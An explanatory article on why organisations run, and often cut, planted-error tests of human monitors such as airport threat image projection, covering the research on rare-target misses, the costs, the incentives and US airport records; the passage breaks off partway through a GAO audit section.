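# Why organisations cut planted-error tests of human monitors, and what keeps such tests in place

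## What a false-error test is and why organisations run them

In a false-error test, an organisation plants an error with a known right answer and shows it to a human monitor as if it were real work. At airports, for example, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun into the image of a traveller's suitcase. A crime laboratory's quality manager sends an analyst a mock case among the real ones. A firm that pays people to label pictures mixes in a few pictures whose labels it already knows.

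The person being tested is an *operator*, which here means anyone paid to watch, check or review a stream of items. Suppose an airport screener sees 1,000 bags in a shift, and software called threat image projection (TIP) has added images of weapons to 20 of them. The *test share*, the fraction of all items that are tests, is 2 per cent. If no traveller brings a real weapon, the *prevalence*, the fraction of items the operator sees that contain an error, is also 2 per cent. A screener who reports 15 of the 20 weapons has a *hit rate* of 75 per cent, and each harmless bag reported as dangerous is a *false alarm*. Tests take paid time and produce no output, so they are easy to cut unless they have a *protected budget*, meaning money or staff that managers of daily operations cannot move to other work.

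Organisations also check their monitors in other ways. An examination is a *declared test*, meaning that operators know about it and can make an extra effort. Researchers who ran a screening trial warned in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Zurich research centre, that their screeners might have tried harder for this reason. In a *blind test*, the operator cannot tell the test from ordinary work. TIP falls between the two, since screeners know that the software inserts threats but not into which bags.

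In a review of past work, a second person checks finished items. This finds real errors, but nobody knows how many there were to find, and the number the second person catches is a poor guide to the total. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite earlier experiments in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. Planting errors solves this problem because the organisation knows how many it planted. In a *covert test*, someone carries a real or mock threat through a live checkpoint without warning the staff. This tests people, machines and procedures together, but results come in slowly because every attempt needs a person and an object.

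### Why people miss rare errors

In the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe's experiments, participants look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. When 20 bags with a weapon are mixed with 20 harmless ones, a typical participant misses about four of the weapons. When the same 20 bags are mixed into a pile of 1,000, making the weapons rarer but no better hidden, the participant misses eight or nine, according to an account of Wolfe's work published by the Boston radio station WBUR (2011).

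People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which is known as the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) brought it to wide attention. When the share of images with a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) showed that training does not remove the effect. It also seems to apply to each kind of item separately. In a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players found 92 per cent of the items that turned up more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that turned up less than 0.15 per cent of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

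Do people see rare targets less well, or do they just become slower to report them? Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how well a person can tell an error from a sound item. The *criterion* (c) is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

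d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher c means a stronger tendency to answer "nothing there". In the pile of 40 bags, the participant catches 80 per cent of the weapons. If the same person wrongly reports 5 per cent of the harmless bags, d′ is about 2.5 and c is 0.4. In the pile of 1,000, the hit rate drops to between 55 and 60 per cent. If d′ has not changed, the false-alarm rate must have dropped too, to about 1 per cent, and c has risen to roughly 1.05. In that case, the person can still tell weapons from harmless items as well as before, but expects weapons less and so is less inclined to report them.

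Most experiments fit that picture. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in criterion (a standardised effect of 1.8) and no reliable change in sensitivity. The smaller studies reported the largest shifts, so the true effect may well be smaller. If the pattern holds at work, operators need a reason to expect a gun, and more training in recognising one will not help much.

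Monitors also tend to miss more signals the longer they watch. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth ran laboratory studies for the Royal Air Force because radar operators were missing contacts on long patrols. He found that detection fell within about half an hour, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on armoured-vehicle crews from the US National Academies, states that people are not well suited to monitoring for infrequent signals, especially when short of sleep.

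Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. One study of working airport checkpoints, cited by CASRA, found that detection began to decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. In CASRA's own trial with Oslo Airport, screeners judged simulated cabin bags for an hour, with twelve seconds for each image. Their hit rate stayed level whether or not they took breaks, although those without breaks reported more stress. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite clinical work that suggests the decline may not occur among people who read mammograms for a living. Rarity is the better supported of the two explanations.

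People check a machine less often and less closely when it is reliable, and they accept wrong answers that they could have corrected by looking for themselves. Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms call this automation complacency. It compounds the prevalence effect, because a better machine makes fewer mistakes for people to find. If software has already sorted the 1,000 bags and got one wrong, the screener is looking for a single target in 1,000 and has good reason to believe it isn't there. An organisation can test for automation complacency with a *reliance drill*, in which it deliberately makes an AI system's output wrong to see whether the user notices.

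### From radar watches to planted signals

By the end of the 1950s, experimenters had established that watchers catch a larger share of signals when signals come more often. This suggested adding artificial signals when real ones are too rare to keep someone alert. In 1964, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent remarked that people had often proposed mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient.

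An early trial had already shown no benefit from false signals. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, ran 14 experiments for the US Army with about 600 National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth and watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up in turn, where the signal was a lamp that failed to light. In the tenth experiment, everyone watched for 135 minutes, with 12 true signals an hour. Two groups also had to respond to false visual signals, at 12 or 6 an hour, and a third had to switch off a loud tone. None of the three groups caught more true signals than the controls, and if anything they did slightly worse.

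The false signals in that experiment came from a separate indicator and looked nothing like the true ones, so a trainee could answer every one without paying more attention to the lamps. Putting two people on the same watch and letting them talk about what they saw did help, as did giving trainees ten-minute rests or occasionally sending in a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant to watch them work. Trainees who earned 20 cents for each detection outperformed the controls for only the first 20 minutes, and after the payments stopped they did worse than people who had never received any.

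### Three purposes

An organisation can plant errors to keep its operators attentive, to measure how well they perform, or to find faults in the whole process around them. A programme can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. The distinction is old in aviation. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996), prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists maintaining vigilance and measuring individual performance as separate issues, each with its own criteria.

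The best recent evidence on attention comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Student participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays that always contained a T into 250 ordinary ones, and told participants after each extra display where the T had been, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. A later experiment removed the feedback for half the participants. The hit rate across both groups rose from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent, and the benefit did not depend on feedback. Planted targets seem to work mainly by making people think targets are more common.

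That helps to explain an apparent contradiction. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes the prevalence effect worse, presumably because it confirms hundreds of times that there was nothing to find. Feedback on the planted items alone shows monitors only the cases where there was something to find.

But the benefit was narrow. When participants searched for both Ts and Os and the researchers planted only one of the two letters, detection of the other did not improve. In a further experiment, eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled whatever the researchers planted most. Searching for letters on a screen is very different from searching suitcases, but an airport whose image library is full of pistols may similarly help screeners find pistols without helping them find an unfamiliar bomb. CREST, a British centre for research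 on security threats, has also cautioned that projected images may not yet look real enough to change how common screeners think threats are.

A test meant to measure performance needs planted errors that are about as hard as real ones, and enough of them. If an operator catches 8 out of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true hit rate runs from about 49 to 94 per cent. With 40 out of 50, it narrows to between 67 and 89 per cent. The reporting software that CASRA sells to airports lets managers set a minimum number of images, and marks screeners who fall short of it for re-evaluation instead of passing or failing them. Hospitals can also measure performance this way. The trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an urban screening service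 over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers.

If planted errors make operators more attentive, a good hit rate is partly a result of the testing programme. An organisation that uses this rate to decide whether testing is still worthwhile is measuring operators who expect tests, and can infer little about how they would do a year after the tests stopped.

Faults in the whole process are harder to test for, because a monitor is rarely the only safeguard. The CTX 5000, the baggage scanner in Cormier and Fobes's plan, examined each bag automatically and cleared it unless the software found a possible explosive. An operator then looked at the images and decided whether the alarm was real. The system's hit rate is therefore the machine's multiplied by the operator's. If the scanner raises an alarm for 90 per cent of bombs and operators uphold 80 per cent of those alarms,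 together they catch 72 per cent. A threat image that first appears on the operator's screen tests only the operator. It doesn't test the scanner or what happens after the operator's decision, such as whether anyone opens the bag. To test the whole process, the planted error has to travel the same route as a real one, as it does in a covert test. But a handful of covert tests a year is too few to keep a screener alert from day to day or to score any one person fairly.

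### Side effects

An operator who expects more errors may report more that are not there. Chen and Howe tested this kind of effect in a simulated breast-screening service. In one arrangement, two people read every image, as in the Australian state of Victoria. In the other, one person read each image and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised prevalence from 4 to 44 per cent. Participants knew about the planted targets, because the researchers reasoned that a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. With realistic-looking tumours, planting raised both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. In an earlier round that used letters instead of tumours, single readers took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but advised against one. Only 14 people served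 as first readers in each experiment, so the result is suggestive at best.

Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but their letters were so easy to tell apart that false alarms hardly ever happened in either condition. False alarms could increase more with harder material, and where real errors are very rare, even a small increase means many extra checks for each real error. If one bag in a million holds a bomb, one extra percentage point of false alarms means searching about 10,000 more bags for every million screened.

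Resentment is harder to measure. Operators can take a hidden test for a trap, especially when a low score sends them to remedial training, and some will try to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones. But airport screeners in research that Becker and colleagues cite said that TIP made the work more engaging. Immediate feedback may be part of the reason, since it tells people when they have done well in a job where success otherwise has no visible result.

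The most serious risk is that a planted error escapes into real use. A projected gun exists only on a screen, and the software identifies it as fictitious once the screener responds. But a mock tumour in a hospital's files could lead to a biopsy for a real patient, and a deliberately faulty part could end up in a finished machine. Whoever plants such an error has to keep a record that the operator cannot see, and remove the error whether or not the operator catches it. The removal is easier to neglect, because nobody downstream is looking for an error the operator missed.

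## How the cost of testing is counted and what gets left out

Keeping track of planted errors takes staff time, and so does the rest of a testing programme. The yearly cost is:

cost = (test share × payroll for operator time) + follow-up time + fixed cost of making and running the tests

Test share is the fraction of items that are tests, not the fraction of hours spent on them, so the first term is accurate only if a test takes about as long as an ordinary item.

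A hypothetical company employs 50 operators, who each work 2,000 hours a year at $40 an hour, so its operator payroll is $4 million. If they spend 1 per cent of their time on tests, that time costs $40,000. Employing two people at $100,000 each to make and run the tests costs another $200,000, five times as much. The programme therefore costs $240,000 before any follow-up, or 6 per cent of the operator payroll.

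Halving the test share saves $20,000, while dismissing one of the two staff saves $100,000, so a manager looking for savings will consider cutting staff first. The remaining person can keep the test share at 1 per cent by reusing old tests, so the programme appears unchanged. But operators who see the same planted errors month after month learn to recognise them.

Some of the fixed cost is hard to avoid, because somebody has to make convincing errors. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how quality staff at the Houston crime laboratory create mock samples and submit them as casework. Large organisations can spread this cost over more tests. If each of the 50 operators takes 100 tests a year, the two staff cost $40 per test. With 500 operators, the same two staff would cost $4 per test.

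### Slow items and follow-up

An organisation can also work out the cost from the number of tests it needs. About 100 per operator is a sensible target for measuring individuals. This figure comes from airport data in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. If an item takes one minute, 100 tests for each of the 50 operators take 83 hours and cost about $3,300. If an item takes 20 minutes, they take 1,667 hours and cost about $66,700. At eight hours an item, they would fill 40 per cent of every operator's year, and no employer would agree to that. Organisations whose work is slow can therefore run far fewer tests, and know much less about each person.

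Follow-up can cost more than the tests. Suppose the operators with one-minute items miss a fifth of their 5,000 tests, and each miss leads to a 15-minute talk with a supervisor who also earns $40 an hour. Counting both people's time, the talks cost $20,000, six times as much as the tests themselves. Successful detections can also take extra time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a screener who spotted a projected weapon then had to examine the same bag again without the projection.

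The cost of false alarms is easier to overlook. At one minute an item, the 50 operators judge 6 million items a year. If the tests raise the share of sound items they report by a tenth of a percentage point, someone has to do 6,000 extra checks a year. At five minutes each and the same wage, those checks add another $20,000. A different department often does them, in which case the cost never appears in the testing budget.

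The accounts record an hour of testing as the $40 wage whether operators are idle or busy, so the figure is only a rough guide to the real cost. Tests that fill idle time cost almost nothing. When a queue is building at a checkpoint, an hour of testing costs the wage and also delays everyone in the queue.

### What the tests have to return

If the only benefit of testing is that operators catch more real errors, a programme breaks even when:

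extra real errors caught × loss per missed error = cost of the programme

The $240,000-a-year programme breaks even with 48 extra catches a year if each missed error costs $5,000, or with one every 42 years if each costs $10 million.

The number of extra real errors caught because of testing is the number of real errors multiplied by the rise in the hit rate, and an organisation seldom knows either figure. Becker and colleagues measured a rise of 5.7 percentage points when they planted extra targets in students' letter searches. There is no reason to expect the same rise at work, but a rise of that size would mean about 57 extra catches if there were 1,000 real errors and only about one if there were 20, so the benefit depends heavily on how often real errors occur.

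| Real errors a year | Extra errors caught a year | Loss per error at which $240,000 breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57 | $4,200 |
| 10 | 0.57 | $421,000 |
| 0.1 (one every ten years) | 0.0057 | $42 million |

A company with 1,000 real errors a year could check this against its own results. At a company with one real error every ten years, the tests would help catch one extra error about every 175 years, so no manager will see the benefit in the records. The case for testing then depends on estimates of a tiny probability and a huge loss, and reasonable people can disagree about each by a factor of ten.

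The break-even calculation also omits the value of what an organisation learns from tests. Tests may show that a scanner is out of adjustment, or that one operator misses half of all knives, which would let the organisation repair the scanner or retrain the operator. The value of these fixes is hard to predict, so organisations tend to budget it as zero.

### Why a clean record looks like waste

If nobody has discovered a missed error for three years, there may have been few errors to miss. The operators may also have caught them, with or without help from the tests, or missed several without anyone finding out. Meanwhile, the programme's cost appears in the accounts every month, so to someone reading them, the $720,000 seems to have bought nothing.

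Even if a record is clean, with no events in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, and advised using it only when n is above 30.

The derivation is short. If an operator misses a fraction p of errors, the chance of getting through n tests without a miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

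(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

An operator who catches all of 100 planted errors could therefore still miss 3 per cent of errors. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 300 tests without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. At 20 minutes an item, 3,000 tests would take one operator half a year. The same rule applies to incidents. Three years without one, counted as 36 months, are compatible with a true rate of about one a year, even if every incident comes to light.

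But the rule gives an upper limit on the miss rate, not an estimate, so it would be a mistake to use that limit in the break-even sum. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in further calculations. Suppose an operator catches all 100 planted errors and then faces 1,000 real ones. The rule's limit of 3 per cent would mean 30 missed errors. Treating every miss rate as equally likely before the tests gives a best estimate of 1 in 102, or about 10 missed errors. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral starting point, gives about 5.

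The article recommends using whatever else is known when interpreting a score. For example, if nearly every colleague with the same training misses one error in ten, a perfect score is probably partly due to luck or easy tests.

Comparing operators by their upper limits is risky too. An operator with a clean record over 50 tests has an upper limit of 6 per cent, while one with a clean record over 300 has a limit of 1 per cent. The gap comes entirely from the number of tests, so a supervisor who ranked the two by it would reward whoever had been tested more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this objection to using the rule for comparisons, and adds that multiplying several upper limits together makes the result even more pessimistic.

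### Who pays and who gains

A checkpoint manager pays for the tests out of a staffing budget, while most of the loss from a missed bomb would fall on passengers, airlines and the public. The calculations so far have been done as if one party bore both the cost and the loss.

The same thing can happen inside a company. Suppose the $240,000 programme prevents losses of $500,000 a year, but only a fifth of those losses would have fallen on the department that runs it. Ending the programme saves the department $240,000 and costs it $100,000. A careful, honest manager could therefore end it, leaving the department $140,000 better off and the company as a whole $260,000 worse off.

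Economists have described this problem in insurance. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) repeats an example from Greenwald and Stiglitz, in which homeowners with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent fires, so it can make sense for a government to subsidise fire extinguishers.

Their own subject is what happens when a worker has several duties and an employer can measure only some of them. In their model, a worker chooses how much attention t to give each task. The employer pays a fixed wage β plus a rate α for each measured result. After allowing for effort and risk, the job is worth this much to the worker:

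α·μ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r α·Σα

Here μ(t) is the result the employer can expect to measure, C(t) is the cost of the effort, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and Σ is the amount of random error in the measurements. When the cost of effort depends only on total attention, the worker gives more of it to whatever pays best. If an employer pays per item checked and doesn't measure care, raising the rate makes people check more items, but less carefully. Measuring care badly is only a partial remedy because, as the last term shows, a noisier measure makes the worker's pay depend more on luck.

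Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should reward a task less strongly when competing tasks are hard to measure, and that a flat wage is sometimes the best contract.

Planted errors measure care, so in principle they should make operators on piece rates less likely to neglect checking. But the head of a department has the same reason to neglect testing if senior managers judge the department on items processed and queue length, and nobody judges the quality of its tests. Rewarding people for test results also creates a temptation to cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. A supervisor whose bonus depends on a team's hit rate could likewise reveal what the planted errors look like.

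In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to secretly check the quality of their output. Workers traded quality for quantity, as the theory predicts, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. In a 2013 version of the paper (Hong and colleagues), the flat-rate workers produced much more and their quality dropped sharply, while workers already on piece rates produced slightly more with no change in quality.

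That is decent support for the theory, though a new reward for speed did the most harm where speed had not been rewarded before. These people were making goods, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people who watch for errors.

A more recent theoretical paper, *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018), argues that an employer with a limited measurement budget should allocate it according to how much workers tend to neglect each task. A shop, for example, might divide its budget between data on a cashier's scanning speed and customers' opinions of the cashier's warmth. A testing programme would plant the kinds of error that operators are most inclined to skim past. Organisations have a reason to plant the easiest errors instead, because those are cheaper. The paper suggests a field experiment that could test its prediction.

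### Why prevention earns no credit

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about ten years studying why companies abandon methods that work. They did more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built simulation models of what they saw. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company, where people won promotion by rescuing projects in trouble but got no credit for keeping projects out of it.

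Repenning and Sterman call the underlying mechanism the capability trap. A team that falls behind can catch up by skipping maintenance or training. Output rises at once because people have more hours for production, and earlier maintenance keeps the equipment running for a while. By the time the equipment begins to fail, the team is further behind than before and has even less time for maintenance. The delay also misleads managers about the benefit of pressure. In one of the paper's examples, a manager demands more output and gets the equivalent of six extra hours of work per person each week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less idling, but the other four come from training and improvement work that people have quietly dropped, so the manager overestimates the benefit by a factor of three.

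Testing fits this pattern closely. In the invented company, ending the tests frees 1,000 operator hours in the first year, while any loss of attention comes later and more gradually. Managers who neglect a factory's machines eventually find out when the machines break down and yields fall. But when a company stops testing its operators, it also stops measuring their hit rate, so the decline can go unnoticed until a serious error gets through.

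None of the case studies involved a programme of planted errors, and a simulation can show only that the explanation is consistent. Still, the mechanism requires just an ordinary delay between the saving and the damage.

### A failed test leaves a record

When an operator fails a test, the failure is documented, and someone outside the organisation may obtain the document. The *Orlando Sentinel* obtained a memorandum from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency responsible for airport screening. According to a Fox News report on the story, 501 of the 830 security officers at Orlando International Airport, about 60 per cent, had failed a threat image projection test in June.

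A figure like that may reflect poor screeners, hard images or a high pass mark, and readers of a headline cannot tell which. An airport that did not run such tests would have had no memorandum to leak, however much its screeners missed.

Lawsuits are another worry. After an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer can use records of failed tests to argue that managers knew about a weakness and did nothing. The lawyer could also fault managers for not testing, but that case is harder to make because there are no test records to cite. A cautious manager may decide that an easy test is safest, since it costs the same and produces reassuring results.

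In every company that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers kept serious design problems to themselves because they feared punishment. At one firm, they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone there overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's faults would come out first. People in that meeting will not welcome a tester whose job is to expose such faults.

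### Quality staff as a reserve: Durham County

The people who run tests or reviews usually know the front-line work well, often because they used to do it, so they are the obvious people to borrow when the front line is short of staff. Social services in Durham County, North Carolina, provide a recent and unusually well-documented example. The reviews there used real child-welfare cases, not planted errors, but reviews compete for staff in the same way as planted-error tests.

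NCDHHS's *Pause in Quality Assurance Case Reviews* (2026), a January letter from North Carolina's health department to county directors, had set a precedent by announcing that the state would cancel its own reviews from the first week of February. These reviews involved random samples of case records and interviews with families. The letter said that the federal government might change the process the state's reviews copied, and that demands on state staff had grown. The pause would let reviewers help in "other areas needing attention across the state".

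Durham's own quality team was already short-staffed. LaShonda Bacote, an assistant director in the county's social services department, reports to its board each month. Bacote's April report, *Customer Accountability and Talent Development Division Board Report* (2026), listed vacancies for one supervisor and two social workers in the team's child-welfare group. In May, Bacote reported that the department had to move the team to front-line casework because it was short of child-welfare staff. Training, quality control reviews and all other child-welfare initiatives were "currently suspended".

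According to the same report, the team had reviewed 100 decisions on whether to accept a report of possible abuse or neglect, and found 97 per cent of them proper. If those 100 were a random sample, the true share of improper decisions could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. A score that high makes a pause feel safe, though nothing suggests that it led to the suspension.

By June, the borrowed staff had completed 46 child-protection assessments, which Bacote listed among the month's highlights. The department could count these assessments, each of which dealt with a particular child, but it had no figure for the reviews that did not take place.

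The suspension was still in force in July, but it did not cover everything. Bacote reported that the team had finished 15 of 22 reviews of adoption payments, and monthly quality scores for food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, continued as usual. Some reviews in those benefit programmes had to meet outside requirements. Those requirements may have protected the reviews, or the benefit programmes may have needed the reviewers less.

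In August, Bacote no longer listed the suspension. Staff had trained on the state's review tool in late July and begun reviewing 30 assessments, while still helping with front-line work. The state also still planned to work on quality. In a later letter, NCDHHS named four areas of child-welfare practice to concentrate on in 2026–27, beginning with safety assessments.

Durham's choice to put assessments before reviews is hard to fault. A missed assessment can leave a child in danger this week, whereas a review can usually wait a month. But the same reasoning applies every month, so a department that is always short of staff will never give reviews priority. Durham began to resume its reviews after about three months, with a new supervisor due to start at the end of August.

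### When a cut is the right decision

Some tests cost more than they return, most clearly when missed errors are cheap. If a missed error costs $2, as a mislabelled picture might, the $240,000 programme would have to produce 120,000 extra catches a year to break even. With 6 million items, that is one extra catch in every 50 items, and few operators miss that many errors.

A later safeguard can also remove most of the benefit. At a loss of $5,000 per missed error, the programme needed 48 extra catches to break even. If a second check already finds nine-tenths of the errors operators miss, the programme needs 480. The organisation should be sure of that figure, and the second checkers may need testing themselves.

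Some tests do not work, such as Bergum and Lehr's false signals, and others can be too easy. Buser and colleagues found that 100 projected images gave a reasonably reliable score only when screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. When nearly all screeners catch nearly all the images, differences in their scores are mostly due to chance, and a manager would do better to replace the images or stop paying for them.

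Planting errors makes little sense where real ones are common. If one item in ten is wrong, carefully rechecking 1,000 finished items will turn up dozens of mistakes, and the organisation learns about the errors it actually has.

Finally, a good programme can be larger than it needs to be. With 100 tests and a hit rate of 80 per cent, the margin of error on one operator's score is about 8 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes 400 tests. For the 50 operators with 20-minute items, the extra tests would add $200,000 a year. If the scores are used only to decide who needs a day of retraining, 100 tests are probably enough.

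## Airport baggage screening: projected threats and covert tests

Airports plant errors through threat image projection (TIP) and covert tests. TIP takes seconds of a screener's time, while a covert test needs a tester, a mock bomb, a bag to hide it in and a meeting with the screeners afterwards. In the United States, both kinds of test ran badly for years, though nobody had decided to cut them.

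### How a projection works

TIP software picks bags at random, usually between 1 and 4 per cent of them, and adds a threat to the X-ray image of each one it picks. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners rotated between four positions at the checkpoint, usually about every 20 minutes. Whoever took over the X-ray logged in with a personal ID, so the software could record each answer under the right name.

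A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software projected it. If so, the projection disappears and the screener examines the bag again, because it may also contain a real threat. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes another message, which alerts screeners when they fail to report a projection in time.

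The message that an image contains no projection may also make screeners relax if they have only ever seen projected threats, even though any threat in the image must then be in the bag itself. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason why airports still need covert tests.

The airport had two types of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 threat images, at least 600 of them bombs. Each object appeared in four images taken from different angles, so a library held only about 250 objects. The average screener saw 345 projections every six months, and so would have seen the average object more than once a year. The airport reported replacing at least a tenth of the images annually. At that minimum rate, replacing a whole library takes ten years, which gives long-serving screeners plenty of time to learn the images.

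Threat image projection (TIP) scores at checkpoints usually leave out false alarms, so a nervous screener who stops every third bag will score well on hit rate alone. The system at one airport counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags had broken the rules on liquids or electronics, so the count was a poor measure of mistakes. One remedy is to show complete stored images of bags, some with a threat and some without. Staff can inspect these images in advance and discard the unrealistic ones. Stored images suit hold baggage better than checkpoints, where the screener sits beside the belt and might notice that the bag on the screen is not there.

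European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose TIP scores fall below a threshold, according to earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite. Some airports also reward or penalise staff for their scores. The United Kingdom regulates TIP for cabin baggage and pays an outside company, QinetiQ, to manage much of it. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* explains that the company manages the set of threat objects and reviews new image libraries for the Civil Aviation Authority and the Department for Transport. It also sends both bodies a monthly analysis of results from UK airports, so someone outside the airports expects their data every month. QinetiQ is describing a service it sells, so this is better evidence of how the system should work than of how well airports comply.

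### How many projections make a fair score

Projected images vary a lot in difficulty. A pistol lying flat in a half-empty bag is much easier to see than a knife seen edge-on behind a laptop. With only a few images, a screener's score depends heavily on which ones come up. Buser and colleagues worked out how many images it takes for this luck to even out, using 1,199,838 projections that 728 screeners had judged between July 2015 and June 2019, at a test share of 2.9 per cent.

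They treated each observed score X as a true score T plus a random error e:

X = T + e

reliability = variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of e)

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variation between screeners' scores comes from real differences between them, and 30 per cent from chance. To estimate it, the researchers randomly split each screener's projections into two halves, calculated a hit rate for each half, and checked how closely the two rates agreed across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

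The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts what happens when a test becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If 100 projections give a reliability r of 0.7, then 200 give 1.4 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.82. The formula matched the airport's data closely, so other airports can use it to plan their own testing. The number of projections needed grew over the four years:

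| Six-month period | For 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2015 | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| January–June 2019 | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight periods | 125 | 214 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues recommend about 100 projections per screener, which gives a reliability of 0.7 if the images are hard enough. That is sufficient for a first impression or for comparing groups, but they advise at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. In the last six months of the study, 82 per cent of screeners had seen too few projections to reach 0.8. An airport that used those scores to decide who needed retraining would have picked some people largely because of bad luck.

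The requirement rose because, as more screeners came close to a perfect hit rate, the differences between them shrank faster than the random error. The screeners may have become better at their job or more familiar with the images, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Replacing the easiest images would help in either case.

The test share determines how long a screener takes to collect enough projections for a fair score. At 2.9 per cent, 100 projections take about 3,450 bags. At 1 per cent they take 10,000 bags, and a part-time screener may not see that many in six months. Raising the test share is the quickest way to get a fair score, but it also interrupts screeners more often when the queue is long.

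The interruptions are short. Screeners had twelve seconds for each image in the trial that CASRA ran with Oslo Airport, and twelve seconds is a reasonable assumption here too. The 1.2 million projections come to about 300,000 a year. Since each one appeared on the image of a real bag that somebody had to inspect anyway, the extra work was mostly the second look after a successful detection. If screeners caught 90 per cent, those second looks took about 900 hours a year, or two hours for each of the roughly 450 screeners who worked there in a typical six months. Even twice that would be less than one full-time job. Very few testing programmes can take so little staff time, which makes the American record harder to explain.

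### Projected guns and real ones

A reliable score can still measure the wrong skill. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at an international airport judged about a third of its cabin-baggage projections unrealistic, with visible flaws where the software had merged the threat with the bag. Some screeners recognise projections because they look artificial, which does not help them find real threats.

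To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners caught real threats, the researchers compared them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests at the same airport, in which recruits tried to get real prohibited items through in their bags. They matched each covert test to the same screener's projections from the six months before and after, and allowed for the type of item, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint and the machine.

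Screeners caught 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of catching an item. For an average screener, that would mean catching about 85 per cent instead of 79. TIP results are therefore useful, but they are too loosely linked to covert-test performance for an airport to safely use them alone to decide who is fit for the job. These findings also come from a single airport. A 2017 study by other researchers found a moderate correlation (0.31) between TIP and covert-test results in one set of data and none in another.

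Screeners did better on projections than on the covert tests, so a TIP score of 90 per cent does not mean that a screener would stop nine out of ten real weapons. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners with one another, or for tracking one airport over time while its images stay about equally difficult.

### Missing results from US airports

In *Aviation Security* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how TSA tested its screeners at nearly 440 airports. TSA required staff at each airport to copy TIP results from the X-ray machines every month and upload them to a national database. But in each year from 2009 to 2014, some airports uploaded nothing.

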